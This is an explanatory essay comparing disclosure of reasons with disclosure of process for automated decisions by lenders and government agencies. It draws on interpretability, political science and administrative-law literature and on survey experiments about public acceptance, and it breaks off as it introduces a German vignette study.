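# Transparency and explainability in algorithmic decisions: whether to disclose the reasons or the process

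## Transparency, explainability and the other terms

Banks, visa offices and welfare agencies use computer systems to make decisions about people or to help staff make them. People who worry about such systems usually ask for transparency, explainability, or both. Transparency concerns what an organisation lets other people see, while explainability concerns whether those people can make sense of it. An organisation can provide either without the other, so anyone deciding whether it should disclose just the reasons for a decision or the whole process behind it needs to distinguish the two.

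A lender might score applicants with the formula 2 × income (in thousands of euros) − 30 × number of missed payments on record, and grant a loan to anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of €34,000 and one missed payment would score 68 − 30 = 38, so the lender would turn her down.

### What the lender could tell her

Suppose the lender writes only that it has refused the loan. The applicant knows the outcome and can try another bank, but she can't tell whether she fell short by one point or forty, whether the missed payment counted, or whether the lender mixed up her file with someone else's.

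Now suppose the letter gives reasons. Borrowers with a missed payment default more often, her record shows one, and her income is too low to make up for it. The letter also names the head of consumer credit as the person responsible for the decision. If she never missed a payment, she can dispute the entry, and without it she scores 68 and gets the loan. The lender might add that an income of €40,000 would have been enough, since 2 × 40 − 30 = 50. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

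Or the lender could disclose the process: the formula, the past loans to which its analysts fitted the weights of 2 and 30, the minutes of the meeting where managers set the threshold, and the log of her application. She could then recompute her score of 38. She could also ask questions that would not have occurred to her from the letter. A missed payment lowers her score by as much as €15,000 less income would, whether she was two days late with a phone bill or stopped paying a mortgage, and she could ask whether the past loans support that. She might also learn from the minutes that the threshold was 35 until the spring, when the managers raised it to 50 because the bank wanted to lend less. Her missed payment would still be a true reason for the refusal, but with the same record she would have got the loan in the winter.

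Transparency is best understood as a four-part relation in which an actor (A) makes its workings or performance (B) available to someone else (C) by some means (M). Here the lender (A) makes its reasons or its formula (B) available to the applicant (C) by letter (M). If the lender shows the formula only to a banking supervisor, in a confidential inspection, it is transparent to the supervisor but not to the applicant. We therefore can't say whether a system is transparent without specifying what it is transparent about and to whom.

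The distinction between reasons and process comes from political science. In *Negotiation in the Crisis of Democracy*, Jane Mansbridge defended closed-door bargaining between legislators. Politicians who negotiate in private can suggest a concession without the press treating it as a surrender, and can admit that the other side has a point. She therefore argued that when negotiation matters, the public should demand transparency in rationale and not in process. She attached four conditions: corruption must be low, citizens must agree to the privacy, the negotiation must represent the relevant interests fairly, and the negotiators must afterwards publish the larger rationale for the outcome. Disclosing only the decision is a natural third category alongside her two.

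Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argued that voters who pick an honest and competent representative with goals like their own can spend relatively little effort monitoring that representative. The loan case differs because the applicant did not pick the head of consumer credit, and their interests partly conflict.

Applied to automated decisions, rationale transparency means disclosing the reasons that justify a decision and who answers for it. Process transparency means disclosing how the organisation reached the decision, including its deliberations, data, code and records of use. Disclosing the process does not necessarily disclose the reasons. The loan formula shows only that a missed payment deducts 30 points, not why the deduction should be 30. A lender could publish its formula, code and data and still owe the applicant a justification, unless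 the minutes of its deliberations record one.

It also matters who controls the disclosure. In *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, Jenny de Fine Licht and Daniel Naurin (2010) distinguish disclosure that the decision-maker controls from disclosure by a third party, such as a reporter or a whistle-blower. A decision-maker in control can make things look better before disclosing them, or move the real discussion elsewhere. They recount that after television cameras came into meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, the former Commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight", because much longer private lunches now preceded the meetings. Similarly, if a lender published the minutes of its credit committee, the committee might start deliberating in private before it met.

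### What machine-learning researchers mean

In machine learning, a program derives a rule, called a model, from past data, and these terms describe the model more than the organisation that uses it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sorted the field's methods into two broad groups. Some models are transparent, meaning that a person can understand how they work. For others, researchers offer post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output.

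Lipton describes three levels of transparency. A model has simulatability if a person can take the inputs and the parameters (the numbers the model applies to them) and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the procedure that trained it, for instance well enough to prove that training will reach a single solution. The loan formula does well on all three. Anyone can compute it by hand, each term has a plain meaning, and statisticians thoroughly understand ordinary linear regression, if that is how the analysts got their weights. The formula is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow directly, with no separate explanation.

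This depends more on the formula's size than its type. Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. With several thousand terms, the lender's formula may be harder to follow than a small neural network. He also warned against reading too much into individual weights. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. If the lender added a term for recent unemployment, the 30 might well shrink, so it doesn't measure how a missed payment affects anyone's ability to repay.

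If the lender replaced the formula with a large neural network, it would have to rely on post hoc explanation. It could show the applicant past borrowers whom the network treats as similar to her, fit a simple formula that imitates the network for cases close to hers, credit each input with a share of the score (feature attribution), or train a second system to put reasons into words. Explanations produced in these ways may not be faithful, meaning that the stated reason may not match what produced the output. Lipton describes a system that chooses actions and a second model that learned to imitate explanations given by human players. The second model's explanations could sound plausible and still misdescribe why the system acted. He does not think people's explanations are much more faithful. Loan officers may decide by one process and explain by another, and he cites reports that admissions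 decisions made in the name of "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised discrimination.

One way to avoid the problem is to use an inherently interpretable model. According to *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023), Rudin holds that one should always strive for such a model where the stakes are high. Lipton was more hesitant, since doctors might trust a transparent model sooner, but patients would be worse off if it predicted less well.

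A model can be transparent in Lipton's sense while the person in front of it understands very little. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, build their definition around that gap:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". Understanding results when somebody reasons about transparent insights into the system, given what the audience already knows. The loan formula provides an applicant with the transparent part. If she doesn't know how weights work, she may see a 30 beside missed payments and a 2 beside income and conclude that income hardly counts, when income earned her 68 points and the missed payment took away 30. Sokol and Flach cite a similar misreading from work by Bell and colleagues, in which a diagram of a decision tree led lay people to think that the feature at the top was the most important.

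Decision trees also show that either the reader or a program can do the reasoning. A reader who knows how to follow the branches can work through a small tree alone. In a large tree every branch is still visible, but most readers can't keep track of them, so a program has to do the reasoning for them, for example by finding a neighbouring branch that ends in a different answer. Explainability is therefore the degree to which someone can make a system's outputs understandable to a particular audience, and the same formula may be highly explainable to an accountant and barely so to her client. Sokol and Flach would judge explainability by what the person can do after receiving the explanation. For example, an applicant who has understood the loan formula, and hasn't just memorised her letter, can work out that two missed payments would require an income of €55,000.

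### Where the usage conflicts

Researchers have not agreed on what these terms mean. Sokol and Flach list seventeen that are often used interchangeably. They also found circular definitions, in which "explainable" is defined using "interpret" and "interpretable" is defined using "explainable".

The most damaging conflict is over transparency itself. If the lender keeps its formula in a safe, the model is still transparent by Lipton's definition, since a person could follow it, but by the four-place definition the lender has been transparent to nobody. If the lender prints the formula in a newspaper, Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, would treat this as a matter of interpretability, which covers how a model functions. Transparency, in Mittelstadt's usage, covers how people designed, tested and govern the system, and readers would learn nothing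 about that from the formula. The four-place definition has the advantage of separating disclosure from intelligibility, and anyone who uses it has to name what the organisation discloses and to whom.

Later papers define even Lipton's three levels differently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as a hierarchy, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton kept them separate and thought that choosing between linear and deep models often meant trading one level for another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical path from input to output is fully open to view, whereas Lipton had meant the training procedure. The 2026 paper still calls interpretability ill-defined, as Lipton did ten years earlier.

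Writers on governance use "transparency" more broadly still. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven matters to address: the algorithm itself, data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. This breadth is useful because unfair results tend to come from the interaction between data and algorithm, and someone reading the code is very unlikely to spot them. The loan formula does not mention sex or nationality, but it could still shut out some group, depending on who in the population has missed payments, which the formula does not show. On this wider view, explainability is a narrow part of transparency that focuses on the model. Larsson and colleagues treat it as one of four facets, alongside how a system's workings are communicated in words and images, the audience's literacy, and the law's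 trade-offs between openness and secrecy.

Lawyers and computer scientists also want different things from an explanation. In *How is ‘transparency’ understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, Yeung and Weller (2018) admit to sweeping generalisation but report that machine-learning researchers increasingly use "transparency" for the ability to inspect a system's inner details, such as its entire code, and "interpretability" for a person's ability to understand why the system gave a particular output. Lawyers ask for reasons, which they distinguish from information such as "You scored 38". Even a full set of reasons may not satisfy them, because they ultimately want to know whether the decision was justified. That depends on whether the decision-maker had the authority to make it, kept out factors that the law forbids and, if it is a public body, followed the procedure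 required by law. If the formula took off 30 points for being a woman, the lender could explain every score perfectly and still break equality law.

### Why outsiders can't see in

Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity, which Larsson and colleagues take as a starting point. The distinction helps match remedies to problems. A company or a state may deliberately keep a system secret. The audience may lack the technical skill to understand what it sees. Or the system may be so complex, and run at such a scale, that its mathematics does not fit the way people make sense of things.

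The loan formula in the safe is opaque to a numerate applicant only because it is secret, so publishing it would make it clear to her. Publishing it would do little for an applicant who never learned to read a formula, though a debt adviser could help her. If the lender used a network with millions of parameters, publishing them would help neither the applicant nor the adviser, and the lender would have to choose between a simpler model and a post hoc explanation. Education is also an uncertain remedy. Larsson and colleagues worry that calls for public "AI literacy" shift the work of scrutiny onto individual users, and they cite a finding by Kaur and colleagues that even data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and failed to notice when models were not working properly.

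### Testing a decision and answering for it

An applicant who understands a decision may still have no way to check it. Scrutinisability is the degree to which an outsider can test a decision or system and find its errors. Lipton, writing when the EU rules on automated decisions were new, thought that a useful explanation would have to rest on falsifiable propositions and come with some way to contest them and change the decision if they turned out false. An applicant can test the statement "Your record shows a missed payment in March", but "Your profile does not fit our criteria" is easy to understand and impossible to test. Even the first statement lets her test only facts about herself. Somebody needs access to the process to find out whether 30 is a sensible weight, or whether the lender held her neighbour to the same threshold.

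Auditability is the degree to which a qualified examiner can check a system against a standard, with or without public disclosure. A supervisor could review the lender's files in confidence without the applicant learning anything. Above all, an examiner needs records, a requirement Mittelstadt discusses as traceability. Unless the organisation logs the right data while the system runs, nobody can reconstruct an output later. If the lender overwrites old incomes whenever customers update them, an auditor who has the published formula still can't confirm that 38 was the right score.

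*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, quotes Kroll and colleagues' view that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. In the loan example, an examiner could find the rule without the source code by submitting invented applications and getting only a yes or no to each. The examiner would soon learn the whole rule, which is that the lender accepts incomes from 25 upwards with a clean record, from 40 with one missed payment and from 55 with two.

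Accountability goes beyond access, because it needs a relationship between two parties. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) sets out Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum may be one person, an organisation or the general public. Actors are people or organisations, which includes the lender but not its formula. The paper compares this with a definition by Lindberg, in which the right to sanction arises when the actor fails to inform or explain. A lender that gives a full and frank account of a terrible decision has met its obligation under Lindberg's definition, while under Bovens's the forum can still judge the decision.

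In the loan example, a lender can be transparent without being accountable if it posts its formula online but ignores every letter about it. It can also be accountable without being transparent to the public if it must answer in private to an ombudsman who can order it to reconsider. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc and colleagues (2023) call transparency the more modest of the two ideas because it does not in itself claim to justify anything. For Williams and colleagues, accountability gives the other concepts force, because a promise of transparency has little effect if nobody can call the lender to account for breaking it.

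### Trust and legitimacy

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is whether its object deserves it. Lipton noticed that researchers who defend interpretability as a route to trust seldom say what they mean by the word. If trust is confidence that a model predicts well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. If trust is the ease people feel with something they understand, interpretability may well produce it, whether or not the model is any good. Lipton also considered trust as willingness to hand over control, and in that sense the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Relying on a loan model does no extra harm if it errs only where an experienced loan officer would also err, but a model that turns down people whom any officer would accept needs supervision.

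Legitimacy likewise has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker deserves acceptance, an idea de Fine Licht and Naurin take from the sociologist Max Weber. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker has the right to decide, whatever people believe. De Fine Licht and Naurin note that decision-makers may gain acceptance by merely creating an impression of openness, and that a fall in perceived legitimacy can be highly valuable when openness exposes corruption. Suppose the lender's published minutes showed that its managers had kept the old threshold of 35 for their friends. Applicants with scores in the forties would rightly think less of the lender. If they had received only refusal letters, each giving a true reason, they might have continued to accept its decisions.

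## The argument for disclosing reasons instead of process

If a lender can lose acceptance by releasing its minutes as well as its letters, an organisation that wants people to accept its decisions has a motive to release only the letters. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) defend something close to that policy for governments. They ask how openness affects people's willingness to accept decisions that officials make with machine learning or predictive analytics. Acceptance matters, they argue, because coercion is expensive for a state and works poorly, apart from the moral objections to it. They conclude that public bodies should normally give the public their reasons and say who is accountable for the decision, without disclosing the whole process. They think much the same holds for private firms.

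They illustrate the problem with a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*. An official types in a claimant's details, waits a moment and announces, "Computer says no." The scene is absurd because people expect officials to give them reasons they could accept, even for a refusal. It would be even more absurd if the official turned her screen round, showed the claimant a decision forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and said that this was the whole process.

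The sketch shows that disclosing the process without the reasons can be useless. It doesn't show that people are better off with reasons alone than with both, which the two authors call "full transparency". Their conclusion therefore needs the stronger premise that adding the process to a good set of reasons does harm. Some of what they say supports that premise, but some supports only the weaker claim that the process adds little.

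### Three phases

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht divide the use of AI in government into goal-setting, coding and implementation. Their example is a program that decides which buildings to renovate first.

In goal-setting, officials choose what the program should aim for, which data it may use and how to weigh the goals against each other. For example, the time since a building's last renovation may conflict with the cost of the work as a guide to whether to renovate. Human officials can leave such a conflict vague, but a program requires weights, so officials have to state the political trade-off with unusual precision. In coding, programmers choose and clean the training data, and decide how accurate the program must be and how much its accuracy may differ between groups of people. Bugs and biases often enter in this phase. Few politicians can read code, so they depend on the programmers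 much as they depend on other experts. In implementation, the program either decides by itself or, more plausibly, makes a recommendation to an official who formally decides. The results then affect the earlier phases, since officials may find that the program discriminates, or may change their goals once they see what those goals imply.

A city that used such a program would disclose very different things under the two policies:

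| Phase | Process transparency | Rationale transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | The officials' deliberations about goals and priorities | Why age counts for more than cost, and who decided so |
| Coding | The programmers' deliberations, the training data and the test data | Why the city chose those data and accepted that error rate |
| Implementation | The source code and records of how staff use the program | Why this building has to wait, and where its tenants can appeal |

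Publishing source code is thus a small part of full disclosure. Under rationale transparency, the city has to defend the program's design as well as its individual results, so a letter to each person affected is not enough.

### Four arguments for opening the process

One argument for full transparency is that people behave better when they know the public is watching. Officials would pursue the public good instead of their own interests, and programmers would take more care over data and tests.

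De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht answer that an audience also makes people worse at deliberating. They quote the philosopher Sissela Bok, who thought that every organisation needs "some shelter" in which to reach a decision. People find it harder in public to change their minds, dissent or ask questions that sound stupid, and AI projects call for many such questions. Officials may care more about avoiding blame than about finding the best solution. They may also spend their time signalling loyalty to their constituents while a badly adjusted program keeps producing decisions quickly. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht also argue that programmers would have to simplify the code considerably before the public could understand it. Simpler code would be easier to game, and firms would have less incentive to innovate, so decisions would get worse and people would accept them less.

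The argument about candour has some support. Naurin, in *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?*, reports that Swedish municipalities have been free to open their committee meetings since 1994. By his count, 49 did so as standard and 54 occasionally, while 186 kept their meetings closed. Some that had opened their meetings reportedly closed them again because discussion had become "too stiff". But Naurin also distinguishes transparency, which lets anyone interested follow a process, from publicity, which requires that a broad audience does follow it. A meeting about the weights in a renovation program may be open to everyone but have no audience, in which case its members would have little reason either to behave better or to posture. Naurin leaves open whether transparency without media attention changes behaviour at all.

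A second argument is that openness helps people understand decisions, and so gives them more confidence in the decision-makers. The reply is that deliberations, data sets and code would bury the few facts that matter to a given person, and that both officials and the public would learn to expect this. Such information overload is a good objection to publishing the process *instead of* reasons. It is a weaker objection to publishing both, because a clear one-page justification doesn't become harder to read when the city publishes the training data on another page.

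Advocates of openness also argue that transparency gives citizens more control. Political scientists describe citizens as principals and their representatives as agents who know more than the principals do. Transparency narrows this gap in knowledge, so citizens can give new instructions or remove an agent who neglects them, and should feel safer about delegating power. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht doubt that people would feel this way. Many already believe that real politics happens out of sight. If they were shown code, they might suspect that the government runs a different "real code" or has built in a back door. And people who discover that they can't follow the code may feel less in control than before they saw it.

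Finally, people may regard an open process as fair whatever it contains. Someone who has no idea how a neural network works can still appreciate that the government has hidden nothing. The two authors counter with research by Grimmelikhuijsen and by Jenny de Fine Licht herself, which found that more transparency does not reliably produce trust or acceptance and sometimes reduces them. They attribute this to disappointment, because citizens imagine that officials define a problem, gather the evidence and weigh every option, and then see them muddle through. That research did not concern automated decisions, but other researchers have since studied those in survey experiments.

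People's disappointment with the process is the best evidence that disclosing it along with the reasons can do harm, in the sense of lowering acceptance. This is also the least comfortable part of the argument, because people become less accepting after learning something true. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht agree that the solution is to improve the process, though they doubt that any political process could satisfy the public completely. They do not try to settle whether officials are entitled to acceptance that depends on people not looking at the process, which is a question of normative legitimacy.

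### The case for justifications

The positive case for disclosing reasons is that they can provide most of what advocates of full transparency want, with fewer drawbacks. Suppose a bank clerk works with an AI assistant that turns down a customer for a loan. The assistant explains that a loan of that size requires a certain amount of collateral, because a stated percentage of people with less have defaulted, and that the customer is 100 short. If she thinks this is unfair, she puts her case to the clerk, who starts an appeal.

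Someone who is given the reasons for a bank's decision knows what it decided, on what grounds and whom to hold responsible, so she has some control. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht borrow a distinction from McCubbins and Schwartz between police patrols, which look for trouble continuously, and fire alarms, which let people act when something is obviously wrong. Most citizens don't want to monitor decisions continuously. Having to give reasons should also improve decisions, because officials must work out beforehand how they could justify them, a point that goes back to John Stuart Mill. Since the process stays private, officials can still ask stupid questions. A short justification is also easier to understand than a full record of the process. Giving reasons signals respect, which may help people who lose to accept the result.

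Relying on customers to challenge decisions works better for some errors than for others. A customer can check only the facts about herself, such as whether she missed a payment. If the rule is bad for a whole group, each member gets an explanation letter that looks reasonable, and nobody has a reason to complain. Someone has to compare many cases to find that kind of error.

### What the argument leaves open to inspection

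De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht repeatedly restrict their claim to cases where perceived legitimacy is the goal, and they offer it as a default. They would still let auditors, researchers and anyone else who can decipher algorithms see the process, and they think this access may improve both the decisions and their acceptance. Officials may also need access to make better-informed choices. The justification must name whoever is responsible, which is useful only if "sufficient mechanisms for accountability are in place". Their argument therefore doesn't support a ministry that shuts out auditors, gives reasons but no route of appeal, or explains individual refusals but not why it chose the program's goals.

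They also acknowledge that the analysis rests on "a considerable number of assumptions and guesses". They ask for research on which reasons are acceptable in a democracy and whether people respond differently to justifications from humans and from machines. They cite McGraw and colleagues, who found that an explanation works as intended only if it reaches its audience and the audience pays attention, understands it and accepts it as legitimate.

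The paper makes an exception for auditors and researchers but doesn't say who would appoint them or whether they could publish what they find. If they could publish, the public would hear about the muddle in the committee and might be as disappointed as if it had watched the meetings. If they couldn't, the public would have to trust their word that all was well, and anyone who suspects a hidden "real code" would probably suspect the auditors too.

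### Window-dressing

Officials who must publish their reasons but not their deliberations can decide first and look for respectable reasons afterwards. This is called window-dressing, and de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht raise the objection themselves. It threatens the core of their case, because if the published reasons are not the real ones, the duty to give reasons does not constrain officials, and outsiders could not tell without access to the process.

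De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht reply that people may not behave so differently behind closed doors, citing a study of lobbyists. In *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin (2007) tested the theory that publicity civilises politics by studying business lobbyists, who might be expected to bargain most bluntly in private. He interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about hypothetical scenarios and compared their answers with previously confidential lobbying letters. He found that even in private, lobbyists had to adapt to the norms of the forum and succeeded by arguing, not by threats or trades. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht infer that a duty to justify decisions has a good chance of keeping officials mindful that they serve the public.

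The study supports less than that. Naurin also concluded that the positive force of publicity is overrated. In his summary of the earlier dissertation, industry lobbyists stressed their selfish group interests more in public than in private. This supports the argument about posturing, but it conflicts with the hope that having to justify themselves in public makes officials more public-spirited. Naurin showed that lobbyists gave reasoned arguments, but he did not show that they were sincere, since they may have chosen whichever arguments would work. He also said it was unclear whether the findings apply to other political actors, and pointed out that a meeting between a lobbyist and an official is not a real decision-making situation.

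The reply is even weaker when applied to the people who build a program rather than to lobbyists. A lobbyist in a closed room has to persuade an official who expects arguments about policy. A city's renovation committee, however, may contain only people who already agree. If they all want to put off work in a poor district, no one in the room requires them to present that preference as a policy argument, and they can write the justification later.

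The reply does not apply to the program itself. Lobbyists adapt to norms because other people can think badly of them and turn them away, but a model that ranks buildings has no audience while it calculates and no reputation to lose. If a second program then writes the explanation, its faithfulness to the calculation has to be tested. An examiner with access to the model can change one input and run it again to see whether the stated reason made the difference, which nobody can do with a committee meeting. So the best answer to window-dressing in the implementation phase comes from the auditors whom de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht are willing to admit, not from the argument about lobbyists.

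Someone who examined only the model would still not notice that a true reason was incomplete. In the loan example, only the minutes show that the managers had raised the threshold.

### Who can game what

The gaming argument can't be tested as it stands, because it assumes that the public must be able to understand the code and that programmers would therefore simplify it. But the advocates of openness whom the two authors are answering want governments to release code even though most people won't understand it. If nobody simplifies the code, information overload makes gaming harder, since applicants can't exploit what they can't find. The risk of gaming would then come mainly from specialists who study the code and sell advice.

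Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give the most careful account of when disclosure leads to gaming. They use the word only for strategic behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. In their view a disclosure can't seriously increase that threat unless four conditions hold at once:

1. The system relies on imperfect stand-ins, or proxies, for what the decision-maker ideally wants to know.
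2. The disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change.
3. Changing them is worth the cost.
4. The change improves a person's result without making that person any more eligible.

The loan formula meets the first condition, because income and missed payments are imperfect signs of whether someone will repay. The applicant can't remove a genuine missed payment from her record. She could work longer hours to raise her income, but then she really would be better able to repay, so the fourth condition fails. She could forge a payslip, and whether that is worth the risk depends on how often the lender checks with employers. She can't manipulate the rest of the process because, as Cofone and Strandburg note, the designer controls the goals, the training data and the type of model.

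By this test, disclosing reasons can be riskier than disclosing the process. A forger who reads in a letter that an income of €40,000 would have been enough knows what figure to write. A clerk who says that a customer is 100 short of the required collateral reveals just as much. Minutes of the meeting at which managers chose the threshold, or an archive of old loans, would help a cheat far less. The risk of gaming may justify withholding particular details from applicants, but not a general preference for disclosing reasons over process.

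Disclosure also helps honest people. The information that lets some people game an algorithm to get an undeserved approval may help others avoid an undeserved refusal. For instance, a woman may remove signs of her sex from her CV because a hiring program wrongly marks them down. Someone else may take a course and become properly qualified. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that making an algorithm transparent may increase its predictive power even when gaming takes little effort. Disclosure could therefore make decisions better or worse overall, and so raise or lower acceptance of them.

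Their larger complaint is that organisations that invoke this danger may have other reasons for wanting secrecy. They treat public agencies, and firms that decide about jobs, housing, education or credit, as agents of the public whose interests differ from the public's. A designer may put too little effort into accuracy when outsiders can't tell how much better the system could be, or may reduce only the errors that people notice. Automation moves this discretion to an earlier stage without removing it. Amazon trained a CV-screening program on its own past hiring, and the program disadvantaged women. An organisation with a problem like this to hide will naturally cite gaming or trade secrets, because it can't justify secrecy by admitting that it has been careless.

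De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht describe a closed room in which people can ask stupid questions and change their minds. Cofone and Strandburg describe how people can also neglect their duties there. Both pairs use the language of principals and agents, but the first asks whether citizens will *feel* in control and the second asks whether citizens can detect neglect. An agency could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

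Cofone and Strandburg are similarly sceptical of the argument that secrecy protects innovation. A government that builds its own system has already paid for the work with public money, and one that orders a custom system can cover the developer's costs in the contract. Secrecy is easier to justify when a firm sells the same product to many buyers and rivals could copy it, though even then Cofone and Strandburg would rarely accept unlimited secrecy.

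They propose starting with error profiles, which show, for each group, how often a system wrongly favours people and how often it wrongly turns them down. In their example, a system with an overall error rate of 10% is right 97% of the time for one group and 65% of the time for another. This is possible if the second group makes up a little over a fifth of the people concerned, and the overall rate would then hide how badly the system serves them. The organisation would have to justify any unexplained gap and, if necessary, disclose more. Measuring errors takes work because, for example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate, perhaps by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly.

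An error profile is short enough to avoid overload, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that it creates no real risk of gaming or of exposing trade secrets. It also reveals the kind of error that a letter of reasons can't. The two approaches have much in common in practice, because Cofone and Strandburg would also let an oversight body see details that applicants might exploit. But Cofone and Strandburg assume for the sake of argument that disclosure to the public or to such a body leads to accountability, which de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht doubt.

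### Fishbowl and reasoned transparency

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, make a similar distinction in American administrative law. Fishbowl transparency is the public's ability to see what government officials are doing, through open meetings, published records and requests for documents. Reasoned transparency requires government to explain why it acted. They see this as roughly parallel to computer scientists' distinction between transparency and explainability, but avoid those terms, partly because an agency may have to explain why it used an algorithm as well as how the algorithm works.

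Coglianese and Lehr add that a sound explanation of a policy applies principles to the evidence and shows why officials rejected the alternatives, which is different from a historian's account of who lobbied whom. American courts likewise do not ordinarily probe what an official was thinking, and ask whether the stated reasons hold up against the record. If this is right, it matters less than it seemed whether the stated reasons are the ones that moved the official. A reason that occurred to her afterwards may still be a good one, and a court can test it without knowing her motive. Some of the worry remains, however. Coglianese and Lehr quote Frederick Schauer's remark that a duty to give reasons drives out illegitimate ones when they are the only plausible explanation. An official with a bad motive could still satisfy that duty if she also had a respectable reason to offer.

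They also insist that reasons depend on some disclosure of the process. An agency can't explain an action without revealing the action and the facts and analyses that support it. When American agencies make general rules, the law has pushed them to publish the information they had before them, including information that counts against the rule. They must also answer serious objections. Such evidence would let the bank's customer check the default percentage that the clerk only quotes to her.

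Coglianese and Lehr think an agency that uses an algorithm to decide individual cases should disclose the algorithm's goal, the data held about the person, the error rate on test data, and proof that the program ran as intended. For the proof, they point to cryptographic methods described by Kroll and colleagues, which can show that an agency applied its announced rules consistently. This partly answers people who suspect a hidden "real code", though most of them would have to trust a cryptographer. These disclosures include more about the system than the clerk's explanation does, but less about the individual. An agency could make all of them without telling a claimant which fact led it to deny her claim. Coglianese and Lehr expect technical methods to provide such explanations increasingly often, but they don't think American law requires them.

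The law may require little explanation of how an agency's model works. The National Marine Fisheries Service listed the beluga whales of Cook Inlet in Alaska as endangered, using a statistical model whose "most realistic" version gave a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years. The state of Alaska objected that the agency had picked one model out of many without explaining why. In 2011 a federal court sided with the agency. The judge relied on factors such as peer review and how well the model fitted past population trends, and did not examine its inner workings or ask for the underlying data. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that machine learning could pass the same test.

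That argument concerns what satisfies a court, and courts are lenient with agencies. Coglianese and Lehr cite Adrian Vermeule's finding that the Supreme Court upheld the agency in more than 90% of the 64 cases since 1982 in which it asked whether an agency had acted arbitrarily. An explanation good enough for a deferential judge may not persuade the person who lost her benefits, and de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht care about her acceptance.

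Secrecy can also leave an agency with no adequate reasons to give. A school district in Houston used a private firm's algorithm to rate its teachers and treated poor ratings as grounds for dismissal. The firm would not reveal its methods even to the district. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to a jury, because they could not challenge their scores without the equations, code and assumptions. Coglianese and Lehr believe that agencies can usually avoid such conflicts, because agencies can require disclosure in their contracts and judges can inspect trade secrets in private. Bloch-Wehba (2021), in *Transparency's AI Problem*, is less hopeful about current law. She argues that freedom-of-information statutes have a limited capacity to hold algorithmic government to account, because governments have outsourced so much of the work to private companies and because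 the statutes tolerate secrecy and require disclosure only on request.

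## Survey experiments on whether people accept automated decisions

Researchers have tested parts of de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's argument on automated decisions, mostly with survey experiments. Participants read a short invented story, or vignette, in which an authority makes a decision about someone. The researchers randomly assign participants to different versions, for instance with and without an explanation, and ask everyone how fair the decision was or how much they trust the decision-maker. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' ratings can be attributed to the difference between the versions.

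### Access and explanation

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) separately tested two elements of transparency: accessibility (whether outsiders can access the algorithm) and explainability. He used a story about a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and one about suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explanations affected trust more than access did, and he concluded that access alone is not enough to build trust. Some of the effect extended to trust in the human decision-maker as well as in the algorithm. The effects were not equally robust in both stories, so an agency can't assume that what works for visas will work for fraud checks.

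The result fits the claim that giving reasons increases acceptance more than disclosing the process does, although access and explanation correspond only roughly to process and rationale. The algorithm is just one part of the process, and an explanation of one refusal needn't justify the rule behind it. The result doesn't show that disclosing the process does harm once people have the reasons. That would require evidence that access lowered trust, and the study found only that access was not enough.

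Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanations raised trust there too, but access to the algorithm also mattered, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. A Chinese agency that had read only the original study might have explained its decisions but kept its algorithm closed, missing trust it could have gained by opening it.

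Access probably has less effect outside an experiment, because a vignette study tells every participant that the algorithm is open. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of British public attitudes by BritainThinks, concluded that few people would know to look for published information about a government algorithm, and that signs, letters and local announcements were more likely to have an effect. A refusal letter reaches people even if they don't look for information.

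### Five versions of a refusal letter

Henning and Langenbach varied the content of such letters in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, a 2024 discussion paper that the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published in 2026. They recruited 4,250 people, using quotas to match the German population aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. They registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

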